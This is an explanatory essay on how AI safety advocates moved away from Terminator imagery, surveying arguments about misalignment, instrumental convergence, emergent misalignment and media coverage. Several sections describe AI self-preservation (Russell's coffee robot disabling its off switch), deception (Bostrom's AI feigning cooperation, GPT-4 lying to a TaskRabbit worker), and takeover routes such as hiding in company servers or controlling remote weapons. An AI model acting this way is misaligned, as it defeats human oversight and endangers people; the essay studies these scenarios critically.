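# How AI safety advocates moved away from "Terminator" imagery of AI risk

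## The killer-robot picture and the people who rejected it

AI safety advocates are researchers, organisations and writers who argue in public that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and that people should work to prevent one. Newspapers often illustrate these warnings with Terminator imagery, meaning armed, humanlike robots that hate people, as in the 1984 film *The Terminator* and its sequels. Since about 2014, many advocates have objected to this imagery. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that began work in 2014, have all said that such robots are the wrong thing to fear. They worry about a very capable system with the wrong goals, which might not have any robots.

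They describe their alternative using four terms. Superintelligence, the title of Bostrom's 2014 book, means an AI that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. Misalignment is a difference between the goals an AI system pursues and what people want from it. In a takeover, AI systems gain lasting control over humanity against its will. Advocates class takeover as an existential risk, a term that covers both human extinction and humanity permanently losing control over its future. The Terminator films depict an attempted takeover by this definition, which is partly why people keep making the comparison.

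### What the films show

In *The Terminator*, a military computer system called Skynet becomes self-aware, starts a war against humanity, and sends a robot assassin, played by Arnold Schwarzenegger, back in time to kill the mother of the man who will lead the human resistance. In *Terminator 2* (1991), the resistance reprograms a robot of the same model and sends it back as a bodyguard. *AI and the silver screen*, an essay from MBZUAI, an AI university in Abu Dhabi, treats that reversal as a small lesson in how objectives shape behaviour. Skynet itself is software, but the face that ended up in the newspapers belongs to one of the robots it uses as tools.

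Humanlike robots are common in films generally. Saffari, Hosseini and colleagues (2021) reviewed 134 science-fiction films in *Does cinema form the future of robotics?* and found 108 distinct robots, counting a franchise's recurring robots once. Of these, 74 were humanlike in shape, and 68 of the 74 could interact with people at close to a human level. Sixty-three of the 74 were metal, at least under the skin, and the metal ones were usually soldiers.

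*Position* (Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues, 2024), a paper against inflated claims about machine intelligence, cites this count when describing the picture of AI that people absorb from fiction. The count partly supports that description. Saffari and colleagues chose films that had a robot in them, mostly for their current popularity, so their sample cannot show how often films portray AI without a robot. But their definition of a robot is loose enough to include Samantha, the bodiless voice in *Her*, and about two thirds of the machines were still human-shaped. Human-shaped machines aren't necessarily hostile, though, and the sample also includes Baymax, the inflatable carer in *Big Hero 6*.

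### Consciousness, evil and robots

The Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* describes a type of article that AI researchers had seen too many times to count. The headline has Stephen Hawking warning about the "rise of robots", the picture below it shows an evil-looking robot with a weapon, and the article suggests that machines will rise up and kill us because they have become conscious, evil or both. The Institute says such articles combine up to three separate misconceptions, about consciousness, evil and robots.

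On this view, consciousness is irrelevant because what matters to people is what a machine does. If a driverless car hits you, it makes no difference to you whether the car felt anything. A machine can also have goals, in the relevant sense, without having feelings, just as a heat-seeking missile has a target. A system that is very good at reaching its goals can do terrible damage without any ill will if those goals are wrong. Nor does it need to be a robot. The Institute holds that a misaligned superintelligence needs "no robotic body, merely an internet connection".

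In the films, Skynet becomes conscious, turns on people and sends robots after them. Consciousness, malice and robots are separate ideas, and the Institute argues only that a catastrophe does not require any of them. That leaves open whether an AI with many robots would be more dangerous than one without.

The Institute's page is undated. It mentions a poll of researchers at a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015, so it cannot have appeared before then. Its reading list includes talks from a 2017 conference, but the Institute could have added those later. The page probably came after the first wave of objections and organized points other people had already made.

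### Who objected, and when

One of those people was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and a co-founder of the research group now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He was tired of hearing about *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* whenever he brought up advanced AI. The forum user MinibearRex (2011), in *[SEQ RERUN] The Logical Fallacy of Generalizing from Fictional Evidence* dates his protest to 16 October 2007 and reproduces a summary of it, in which the mistake is to draw conclusions about the real world from statements that somebody invented and selected for a story.

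Yudkowsky's reasons had little to do with robots as such, and would apply just as well to a film about friendly ones. A storyteller has to commit to one course of events, while an honest forecaster has to spread belief over many and often say "I don't know". Stories also have to entertain, and Yudkowsky borrowed Bostrom's observation that sudden human extinction would make a dull film, even if it is much more likely than heroes beating back an army of robots. When a conversation opens with a film, even to refute it, people ask whether the future will look like this film or that one, and never ask what kinds of AI somebody might actually build.

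In 2014 the subject reached the general press. Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, and in August Elon Musk recommended it on Twitter, adding that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Hawking warned that AI could "spell the end of the human race", a phrase the journalist Danny Fortson still quoted about five years later. Altmeyer and colleagues, citing other researchers' work on social media, report that Hawking's interview remarks spread widely, while news of actual harms involving AI, such as a death in a self-driving Tesla, did not.

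Sceptics responded quickly, and several of them addressed the film. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2014), in *The Myth Of AI*, a talk published on Edge.org on 14 November, called the fears a kind of religious mythology laid over ordinary engineering. He said that algorithms that everyone trusts too much would bring "not so much a rise of evil as a rise of nonsense", and contrasted this with Skynet. In the discussion that followed, the psychologist Steven Pinker complained that AI dystopias project a "parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence, and questioned why a clever machine would want to depose its masters.

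MIRI published *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014) four days after Lanier's talk. MIRI agreed with Pinker that expecting machines to behave like "megalomaniacal despots" was anthropomorphism, and denied that it or Bostrom expected any such thing. Its worry was that taking over the world would be useful for almost any goal a superhuman AI might have. The exchange shows a practical reason for advocates to care about the killer-robot picture, since critics who mistook the film for the advocates' argument could seem to refute that argument by refuting the film.

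Russell joined the discussion shortly afterwards. As co-author of the standard AI textbook, he was harder to dismiss as an outsider. He called his reply "Of Myths and Moonshine", after the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who in 1933 rejected the idea of energy from atoms as moonshine, less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell conceded that people had made many bad arguments for worrying about AI, including ones in which consciousness and evil intent arise spontaneously, but he objected that the sceptics were answering those and ignoring the better ones. AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk* (2017) reproduces his central sentence, in which he describes the concern as "not spooky emergent consciousness but simply the ability to make high-quality decisions". High-quality here means good at achieving whatever objective the machine has, and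 Russell worried that this objective may not match human values, which are very hard to pin down. He was describing misalignment, though he did not use that noun in the passage.

About 70 researchers met in San Juan, Puerto Rico, for a conference on AI safety to which the Future of Life Institute invited no reporters. Afterwards, in January 2015, the Institute released an open letter titled *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. According to Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015), news outlets read it as a call to protect humanity from machines and to rein in research. The magazine singled out CNET and BBC News, neither of which had quoted any of the researchers behind the letter. Viktoriya Krakovna, a founder of the Institute, was alarmed that coverage focused almost exclusively on superintelligence.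 She said the letter was meant to show a community of responsible people trying to build beneficial AI.

The people making these complaints did not agree with one another. Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who contributed to the letter, told Popular Science that AI taking over was "not that big of a worry for us". He objected to the press focusing on superintelligence at all when there were nearer problems, such as a mortgage company's software breaking privacy law. Russell and MIRI had nearly the opposite complaint. They wanted people to take superintelligence seriously and thought killer-robot imagery made that harder. Popular Science sided with Selman, then added an update reporting that Musk had just committed $10 million to research that the Institute would oversee. In the update, the magazine also admitted that it had underplayed the Institute's interest in superintelligence.

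Bostrom got similar treatment later in 2015, when The Register ran an interview with him under the headline *Meet the man who inspired Elon Musk’s fear of the robot uprising*. But the article itself explained that Bostrom's book was not about an evil robot bent on wiping out humanity, and that much of it dealt with machines that carry out a badly chosen goal too well. Bostrom himself complained in the interview about being taken for a pessimist. He thought that "both outcomes are on the table, the extremely good and the extremely bad".

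By 2016 the disclaimer was standard enough for Amnon Eden to remark on it. In *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for policymakers, Eden (2016) observed that serious authors distance themselves from the film story by stressing the danger of *indifferent* machines over hostile ones. He also complained that articles on AI were often illustrated with Schwarzenegger's cyborg face, and that critics attributed film plots to authors who had rejected them. Eden had co-edited a book of essays on the subject, and he based his generalisation on reading that literature, without counting cases. It does fit what the advocates were writing. For example, Dafoe and Russell (2016), in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, blamed the media for the idea that the risk had to come from "spontaneous malevolent consciousness". But Eden also mentions that Hawking and his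 co-authors had used a film to make their point in 2014, so advocates did not always distance themselves much from films.

Russell eventually made his objection a condition of interviews. In 2019, when his book *Human Compatible* was new, he told Fortson, who was interviewing him for *The Times* of London, that he "won't do an interview until you agree not to put a Terminator on it". He said the press was fond of putting one on anything to do with AI. But Fortson admitted at the end of the piece that his own newspaper had recently illustrated a review of Russell's book with a Terminator robot.

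### The awkward case of "Slaughterbots"

Fortson also thought Russell's request "a tad ironic". In 2017 Russell and the Future of Life Institute had released "Slaughterbots", a short film in which swarms of palm-sized drones, each carrying an explosive charge, hunt down student protesters and congressmen and explode in their faces. The film could reasonably confuse anyone whom the same people had just told to stop worrying about killer robots.

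The film belongs to a separate campaign against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person deciding each attack. In that campaign, the danger comes from the people who would use the weapons. The Institute had published an open letter on the subject in July 2015, six months after the one about research priorities. In the passage Eden quotes, the letter predicts that such weapons will reach terrorists, dictators and warlords, mostly because of their low cost. Unlike nuclear weapons, they need no rare materials, so every major military could mass-produce them, and they would then reach the black market. Russell made the same point to Fortson with the example of "two guys in a truck" launching drones by the million.

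In this story the machines work properly and kill the people their owner wants dead. A drone perfectly aligned in the narrow sense of doing what its user intends would be the worst kind. In a takeover by a misaligned system, by contrast, the machine pursues something its makers never wanted. The technology required also differs. Russell said that slaughterbots were already possible, and that the Swiss defence department had built one after seeing the film, to find out whether it could. He expected superintelligence within his children's lifetime, but added that he was probably wrong about the date. Governments could agree not to build the weapons, but such a treaty would do nothing about a badly specified objective in a system that has no weapons. To address that problem, Russell wanted engineers to stop giving machines fixed objectives.

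The Institute separates the two subjects on its myths page, where it lists lethal autonomous weapons among the real controversies. The film doesn't explain the distinction. It shows small machines killing people, and viewers could confuse the two warnings because the same professor and institute are behind both. The word "decide" adds to the confusion. Russell told Fortson, "We shouldn't make machines that can decide to kill people," a description that also fits Skynet. But Skynet decides to go to war, whereas a drone "decides" by matching a face or a uniform to a description somebody loaded into it.

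In 2014, three years before the film, Lanier argued that the distinction hardly matters. He imagined cheap, 3-D-printed assassination drones and asked whether it made any difference if disaffected teenagers or an AI sent them out. It makes none to the victims, and Lanier concluded that the real problem was the "actuator", the part that touches the physical world, and that the AI was of little importance. MIRI replied that this was like crediting humanity's rule over the planet to its muscles. Lanier's argument is sound as advice about drones, because restricting them would help in both of his scenarios. But it works as a general account of AI risk only if the harm has to pass through a device that somebody could have restricted beforehand. MIRI denies that it does, saying that an internet connection would be enough.

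Still, the two warnings overlap in Lanier's version with the AI in charge, where software takes over the printers and sends out the drones itself. Weapons that people build to use on each other would also be available to a misaligned system. In the films, Skynet starts out as a military system, and the first weapons it turns on humanity are human-made.

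## Competence without malice, and danger without a robot body

Advocates replaced the film's imagery with two claims, that an AI could ruin us without malice and that it could do so without robots. Someone could accept either claim and reject the other.

### The coffee robot and the anthill

Russell illustrated the claim about motive with a short example in his June 2016 *Scientific American* article, *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* A robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee has a strong incentive to disable its own off switch, or even to exterminate anyone who might interfere, because it can't fetch coffee if it's switched off. Nobody gave it a survival instinct, and it bears no grudge against the people in the café.

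Russell calls Hollywood's armies of evil killer robots "just silly", but his next paragraph introduces a robot that might kill people. His reasoning doesn't depend on the robot, since a program that orders coffee over the internet would have the same reason to keep running. The robot is a more vivid example, though, and readers who remember only the image will remember a dangerous robot.

The Future of Life Institute uses an analogy with ants. People don't generally hate ants, but if they want to build a hydroelectric dam and there is an anthill on the site, it's "too bad for the ants". The coffee robot attacks people because they could stop it, whereas the ants could never stop the dam and are harmed only because they live in the area to be flooded.

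Without the pictures, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. A machine can be very good at reaching its goals, whatever those goals are.
2. Its goals may differ from what people want.
3. Most goals are easier to reach with more resources, and with the machine still running.
4. So a capable machine with the wrong goals may take what people need, or stop them from interfering, without any ill will.

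Step 1 is a modest claim that Bostrom called the orthogonality thesis. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) explains it as the idea that intelligence alone doesn't guarantee any particular final goal, such as human welfare. The thesis implies that a highly intelligent machine wouldn't automatically be kind, but not that it would likely be unkind.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) collects several real examples of step 2. One agent earned reward for keeping down the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see, so it put a bucket over its head. Another learned to open chests with keys, then hoarded keys and ignored the chests. But Thorstad points out that a machine that valued people drinking green tea slightly too much would also count as misaligned, without killing anyone. The argument needs a machine with goals so far off that it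 would accept the ruin of humanity to achieve them. Thorstad doubts that systems trained on most of human writing will turn out this way. He tested one of Russell's nightmare scenarios on the language model GPT-4o, asking whether it would give everybody tumours in order to cure cancer faster. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

The refusal is weak evidence because it shows only that the model can produce our objections to mass tumours. Russell was worried about what a machine does while pursuing a goal, and a machine could recite those objections without giving them any weight when it acts. Thorstad is more convincing when he says that such a system is unlikely to misread "cure cancer" as crudely as a program hard-coded to increase one number.

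Philosophers have disagreed most about step 3, usually called instrumental convergence, the claim that very different goals make the same intermediate aims useful, such as gaining resources and staying in operation. Thorstad objects that people infer from "power would help most agents" that "most agents will seek power", and then that "they will seek enough of it to disempower humanity for good". Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he cares about other things too. He thinks none of the leading arguments, including the mathematical ones, establishes the last claim.

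Tarsney is more sympathetic to the idea. He models our ignorance of an agent's goals by generating them at random, and shows that power, on several definitions, tends to be useful to such an agent. But without knowing what the agent wants, people often can't tell which of two options offers more power, such as a fleet of ships or a large farm. The prediction is more precise for an agent with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. This suits the advocates, whose worry was always about superintelligence, but it means the theory predicts least about the weaker systems that people can safely study.

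The case that machines will seek survival, Russell's own example, is weaker than the case that they will seek power. *The Veto Variable* (2026) quotes the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who gives no better than even odds that an agent will make choices that promote its own survival, though he finds a bias towards keeping its desires intact and its options open. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) adds that the coffee robot has a reason to survive only until it has fetched the coffee, while a machine with a broad goal would have one for much longer. Russell thought engineers could remove the incentive to survive by making the machine unsure what people want. Someone reaching for the off switch would then be evidence that the machine is about to do something they don't want, so it would serve its own goals better by letting them press it.

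These objections weaken the prediction that capable machines will seek power by default much more than they weaken the advocates' reply to the film. That reply requires only that a machine *can* do terrible harm without malice, and one sufficiently capable machine with a bad enough goal would be enough.

### Models that talk like villains

The Institute also calls the fear of machines turning evil a "red herring". But in 2025 some models began to sound evil. Jan Betley, of the nonprofit Truthful AI, and several colleagues had fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means they trained it further on a small, specialised dataset. The dataset held 6,000 examples of computer code with security holes, none labelled as bad. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) reports that when they asked the model for philosophical thoughts, it replied that "Humans should be enslaved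 by AI", and when they asked for a wish, it said it wished it could kill humans who were dangerous to it. It gave malicious answers 20% of the time on a selection of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set, while the original GPT-4o almost never did. Betley's team named the effect emergent misalignment.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, OpenAI's Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They searched for features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, and found one that they named "toxic persona". Turning it up made the ordinary model misbehave, and turning it down made the fine-tuned ones behave. They think the model had already learned how nasty characters talk, and the bad training made it talk like one. *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, OpenAI's follow-up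 from December 2025, reports that the same training also weakens features that belong to the model's usual helpful manner.

The evidence does not establish that stories like *The Terminator* taught the models to talk this way. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for text that activated similar features in four open models, and repeatedly found villains, domination and harmful machines or people. Training models on those documents did not reliably make them misaligned. It worked only after a language model had rewritten the same material as instructions and responses.

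Other researchers doubt that there is a consistent evil character at all. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tried 12 combinations of model and training data. They found that questions closer to the training examples in the original model's internal representation drew nastier answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and nastiness. Models that were only instructed to play an evil character did not show this pattern. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned one model on six kinds of bad data, then asked each version whether it was more like a description of an aligned AI or a misaligned one. The versions trained on bad medical, financial and extreme-sports advice nearly always chose the misaligned AI. Those trained on insecure code and bad legal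 and security advice chose the aligned AI every time, but still gave harmful answers.

The Institute's claim that malice is unnecessary still stands, partly because these experiments hardly test it. Wang and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent or promoted something illegal or unethical, but not if it merely expressed a desire for more power, which is what instrumental convergence predicts.

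Calling machine malice a "red herring" now looks too strong, though. Pinker complained in 2014 that people were projecting their own psychology onto intelligence, but language models learn from human writing and can pick up some of that psychology, or a good imitation of it. Whether a model feels any hatred matters as little as whether the driverless car felt anything. A system that acted out a malicious role would have the wrong goals in the sense the advocates meant.

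But the experiments don't support the film's version, in which the machine becomes self-aware and attacks its makers. Researchers caused the hostility by training models on bad data, and in OpenAI's test, training on 200 good examples was enough to remove it. They also measured only the models' answers to questions, and did not see a model carry out a plan.

### What "merely an internet connection" could mean

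The Institute claims that a misaligned superintelligence needs only an internet connection "to cause us trouble". It could outsmart financial markets, manipulate leaders, invent weapons, and get people to do its work by paying or tricking them. "Trouble" could mean that an AI without a body could do great harm, that it could seize lasting control, or that it could keep itself going with no human workers.

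The easiest of these claims to accept is that an AI without a robot body could do great harm, since many people already take instructions from computers. Readers of Understanding AI, a newsletter by the journalist Timothy B. Lee, pointed out that warehouse staff pack items according to a computer system's instructions and that drivers follow map directions. Lee, a sceptic about AI doom, called these good examples but had trouble seeing how causing traffic jams could lead to taking over the world.

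Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes four phases in which an AI that starts without a body could take over. At first the AI depends on its programmers to improve it. Then it becomes better at AI design than they are and improves itself. In the third phase, it prepares in secret while pretending to cooperate. In the last phase, it is strong enough to act openly, perhaps starting with a strike that wipes out humanity. The weapons Bostrom imagines for this strike include enormous numbers of robots the size of mosquitoes, though he meant the details only as illustration.

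A more recent version of the story appears in a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose fictional AI escapes its makers as software and ends up inventing microscopic factories that copy themselves. Reviewing the book in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) objects that intelligence is not the same as power, and that the AI clears each obstacle partly because the people in the story are careless. Better security at AI companies and laboratories would stop the AI at several points.

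### Karnofsky's three hundred million remote workers

Holden Karnofsky wanted an argument that didn't depend on superintelligence or exotic weapons. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, he assumed an AI only about as capable as a person working remotely and asked how many copies its developer could run.

Karnofsky's figures came from a report by Ajeya Cotra on how much computing such an AI might need. He assumed about 10³⁰ calculations to train it and 10¹⁴ calculations per second to run one copy. The training computation would therefore be enough to run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. A developer who used that much computing again over one year could run about 300 million copies for that year. Karnofsky put the world's working-age population at about 5 billion, so the copies would equal roughly 6% of it. He gave the range as 5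 to 10%, and expected the copies to earn money and rent computers to run more copies.

Both inputs were assumptions, because the machine did not exist. Karnofsky assumed that it would arrive around 2036 and that running each copy would take a tenth of the computing power in the report's central estimate. If only that second figure is changed back to the central estimate, the 300 million copies become 30 million. (Karnofsky says that using the report's central assumptions throughout would give a higher number than his.) He also assumed that the copies would all work together against humanity, and left the question of why for later.

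Even if there were 300 million AIs working as remote workers, they would have no bodies. In answer to the question "How can AIs be dangerous without bodies?", Karnofsky says they could recruit human allies, make money, and operate robots and military equipment from a distance. He also compares them to a huge population of skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down our civilisation over the internet. We would be right to worry about those people, but the comparison leaves out the AIs' main weakness, which is that they would run on our power stations rather than their own. Karnofsky acknowledges that the threat of unplugging would make things harder for them. He thinks they would get round it by having allies rent property and servers for them, or by hiding inside a company's own machines while appearing to do their jobs.

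### Who repairs the power lines?

Lee knew Karnofsky's post but wasn't persuaded by one step in it, where the AIs develop enough military equipment to overpower civilisation. He asked what an AI would actually do with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million workers. He argued that a large factory needs a permit almost everywhere in the developed world, and the local authorities will want to meet the chief executive. The workers will figure out what they are building, and some of them will tell the government. A remote island would need ports and airports first, and somebody would notice the deliveries. Small secret workshops could make small arms, but not the equipment needed to win a global war.

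Lee makes a strong case against the danger from an AI that starts as an outsider. But in Karnofsky's main scenario, people have already deployed AIs throughout the economy and given them control of many robots and weapons, because doing so is profitable. Lee agrees that this would put us in trouble, and he proposes keeping AI out of weapons and key infrastructure. So the two disagree mainly about whether people will give AI bodies, and less about what it could do without them. Remotely operated machines can answer Lee's objections to the claims about great harm and seizing control, but only if the machines already exist and the AI can gain access to them.

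The same two claims can still hold if an AI has human helpers. The usual illustration is GPT-4, which supposedly hired a worker on the website TaskRabbit and lied about being visually impaired so that the worker would solve a captcha for it. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) corrects the story, explaining that OpenAI's researchers told the model to use TaskRabbit, gave it an account and a false identity, and dealt with the worker on its behalf. The model did make up the excuse. The episode is very weak evidence that an AI would think of recruiting people by itself, though GPT-4 was an early model and later ones may do better. In another discussion on Understanding AI, Lee doubts that even a superintelligence would be very persuasive, since people trust those they know and have met, and an AI starts off with no friends. But an AI wouldn't need friends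 to hire people for a good deal of paid work, as long as it seemed a plausible employer.

Even if many people helped an AI, that would not show it could survive without human workers. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee debate when an AI could. Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could keep growing after every human had died. It would have to run the mines, power plants and chip factories and repair whatever broke. She guesses that today's AIs depend on tens of millions of people. Lee adds that many of these people know things nobody has written down. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with the machines and textbooks left behind. Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not become self-sufficient within ten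 years, while Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within twenty. They disagree largely because they have different views of robots, which a later section covers.

Cotra says that an AI would seem to need self-sufficiency to drive humanity extinct. An AI that killed the people who run its power stations would soon stop running itself. But dependence on human labour protects us much better against extinction than against losing control. Cotra and Lee can both imagine an AI that takes over while still needing people, by running a society through workers who wear cameras and earpieces and do as they're told. Lee thinks this could become possible a decade or more before robots could replace those workers, though he hopes nobody would put up with it and thinks it would take tens of millions of people.

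Only new technology could let an AI survive without human workers. One version is a crash programme to build ordinary robots. Luisa Rodriguez, introducing an interview with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, describes his picture of superintelligent systems turning car factories over to robots and creating a robot economy in months. Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years just to get from a good prototype to hundreds of millions of cheap, repairable machines. The other version relies on tiny self-copying devices, perhaps partly biological. Cotra won't put a very low probability on it. Lee objects that inventions need physical tests. A million fast AIs could design a rocket sooner than people could, but somebody would still have to build it and see whether it flies. Better simulation would reduce the number of tests, but nobody knows by how much for a technology that doesn't exist yet. In both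 versions, the AI survives without people because it has acquired physical bodies, even if they are too small to see.

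## How the argument over the picture affected public debate

An AI that pretends to cooperate and then attacks with machines under its control sounds a lot like Skynet. In a 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI Risk Is Like Terminator; Stop Saying It's Not*, skluug argued that advocates should admit this. Advocates had by then spent eight years correcting journalists about the film, and skluug thought the advocates themselves had misunderstood it.

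### Skynet's motive

The post is a response to several well-known people. In March 2021 a podcast host asked the journalist Kelsey Piper whether the scenario in *Terminator 2* could really happen. Piper said that AI risk didn't look much like the film, and that stories in which robots "develop a deep loathing for humanity" had damaged work on the subject. In a 2018 interview with Yudkowsky, the podcaster Sam Harris dismissed the idea of spontaneously malicious machines as a cartoon fear. Yudkowsky agreed, and complained about journalists who illustrated every article with a Terminator.

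But Skynet attacks people to protect itself, not because it hates them. In the first film, a character explains that the system came to see all people as a threat, "not just the ones on the other side". In the second, its operators panic and try to pull the plug, and Skynet fights back. Russell's coffee robot follows the same reasoning when it disables anyone who might switch it off. skluug suspects that people who remember a hateful machine are thinking of *The Matrix*, where one of the machines compares humanity to a plague.

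Skluug is right on this point, and the usual disclaimer misdescribes the film. The Future of Life Institute's complaint about consciousness is more accurate, since *Terminator 2* gives the exact minute when Skynet becomes self-aware.

skluug concedes some other differences. Nobody expects time travel. Skynet also isn't very clever, and fights a long war against humans when a superintelligence would presumably have invented something to end it quickly. But skluug points out that this makes the real worry "worse than Terminator", which is an odd thing to express by saying that it isn't like *Terminator*.

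A better objection is that many researchers don't expect one system to attack suddenly. Dylan Matthews made this case in a Vox article headlined "AI disaster won't look like the Terminator. It'll be creepier." He drew on two scenarios by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, and took one to be about machines that are very good at persuading people. Christiano later said this was a mistake. By "influence" he had meant control over resources in general, including the military, and he thought this scenario "really is more like Terminator". Karnofsky's scenario from the previous section, in which hundreds of millions of AIs operate military equipment remotely, is also fairly close to the film.

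However, the post defends the film's plot and contains little about robots, while the newspapers were printing a picture of a metal skeleton with a gun. The picture alone doesn't show why Skynet attacked or that it was software. So the film can be a decent sketch of the problem even if a still from it is a bad illustration.

### Should advocates use the film anyway?

skluug thinks that most advocates reject the comparison for a simpler reason: people find *Terminator* silly, and advocates don't want to sound silly. The trouble is that people find it silly largely because a machine exterminates humanity in it. If you tell someone that AI risk is nothing like *Terminator*, and then describe machines killing everyone, they will wonder whether they have misunderstood you or whether you are hiding something.

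The post also treats the film as a wasted opportunity. It quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who recalls that *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* drew a lot of attention around the time that efforts to track asteroids won political support. But Ord adds that people had just watched a comet hit Jupiter, so the films weren't the only influence, and he isn't optimistic about repeating the success with other risks.

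Critics of AI risk arguments also used the image of killer robots. In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese technology company Baidu, compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In 2019 Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador wrote "Don't Fear the Terminator" for *Scientific American*. They argued that animals want to survive and dominate because they evolved to, and that machines have no such evolutionary history. Russell replied to LeCun online by again using the example of the coffee robot, which resists being switched off even though it has no survival instinct.

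LeCun and Zador's argument doesn't depend on the film in its title, so better pictures probably wouldn't have won them over. The film was also a poor choice for their purpose, because Skynet attacks for roughly the reason Russell gave.

### How often did the press use it?

Researchers could test whether *Terminator* helps or hurts warnings about AI by showing some people a warning that invokes the film, showing others the same warning with the usual disclaimer, and comparing how seriously each group takes it. None of the studies discussed below did this, and none isolates the effect of the advocates' change of message, so their evidence is indirect.

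People who work on AI think this imagery was common. Nieman Lab, which covers journalism, reports that many computer scientists privately complain of relentlessly negative coverage obsessed with "killer robots". *Population health AI researchers’ perceptions of the public portrayal of AI* reports interviews with 18 researchers in Britain and Canada, 13 of whom brought up exaggerated public portrayals. One described a culture of reporting AI as though "it's from the films".

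One team of researchers gave the name "Terminator Syndrome" to the belief that film imagery has turned the news against AI. They ran Google's sentiment-analysis software over news coverage from 1956 to 2018 and did not find the alleged negative tone. Their analysis measured only tone, however, and a positive article can still carry a picture of the Terminator.

In the thesis *From Skynet to Siri*, Obozintsev (2018) looked for references to fictional AI in 64 items about AI, a random tenth of the search results from three American newspapers and CNN for 2007 to 2017. Of these, 43 presented AI as a source of social progress and 21 as something that could get out of control, with some doing both. The second count is shaky because the two coders' agreement on that category may have owed more to chance than to shared judgement. Only nine items mentioned any fictional AI, and there were four mentions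 of *Terminator*.

Those four mentions typically came in articles about autonomous weapons. If that pattern holds more widely, journalists mentioned the film more often when writing about armed machines, which it fits reasonably well, than when writing about misaligned superintelligence. But 64 items is a small sample, and Obozintsev coded what the articles and broadcasts said, while Russell's complaint was about what editors put next to the text.

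Killer robots did not dominate later coverage either. *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) found that 55% of the coverage it examined from March to October 2020 presented AI as progress and 33% as a danger out of control. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* summarises an analysis of newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil from 2020 to 2023, which found the reporting more critical and nuanced than people had assumed.

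*Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) is the largest of these projects. They analysed 371,312 newspaper articles and about 1.4 million posts from verified Twitter accounts, and carried out 57 interviews with AI professionals. They describe three ongoing debates: whether people design AI's abilities or the abilities emerge from scale, whether an AI is a tool or something like a mind, and whether to slow development down. The film is mostly relevant to the debate about minds, while advocates have cared more about the one over slowing development. But the articles and posts start in 2018, four years after the big wave of objections to the film, so they can't show what the objections changed.

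Better Images of AI, a project that began in 2021, offers editors free illustrations to replace pictures of humanlike robots and glowing brains. Its organisers object that the usual pictures misrepresent today's technology and hide the people who make and use it. Their objection differs from Russell's, though a photograph of a data centre might address both.

### What people have in mind

Many Americans think of robots when asked about AI. *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (Nader, Toprac and colleagues, 2022) reports on a survey of 1,222 people in spring 2020. When asked for one word to describe AI, 36.7% gave an answer like "robot" or "android". When respondents could choose several images that came to mind, 647 picked helpful robots, 527 picked killer robots and 382 picked a disembodied voice.

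People who think of killer robots do not necessarily expect them. Only 228 respondents, about 19%, said AI could take over the world, compared with 624 who said it could replace human jobs. When asked whether they tended to think of AI as having a body, 16.3% said they did, and about half said it depended on the context. This suggests that people can picture a robot when they hear "AI" without believing that AI has to be one.

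Nader and colleagues also found that people who got their information about AI from entertainment were no more likely than others to think it could take over. Those who thought entertainment portrayed AI realistically had about 1.3 times the odds of believing a takeover was possible. Nader and colleagues report this as statistically significant, but a standard test on their published counts gives a difference that could easily be due to chance. The same people had about 2.8 times the odds of being optimistic about AI, which is evidence against the idea that films simply frighten everyone.

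Brewer and colleagues surveyed 1,936 American adults in March 2020 and let them answer in their own words. Of these, 554 mentioned robots, 56 mentioned AI taking over or ending the world, and 35 (less than 2%) mentioned *Terminator* or Skynet. Mentioning a fictional AI was not significantly related to support for AI. The team questioned 1,205 of the same people again later that year and found that watching science fiction did not, on its own, predict a change in their support.

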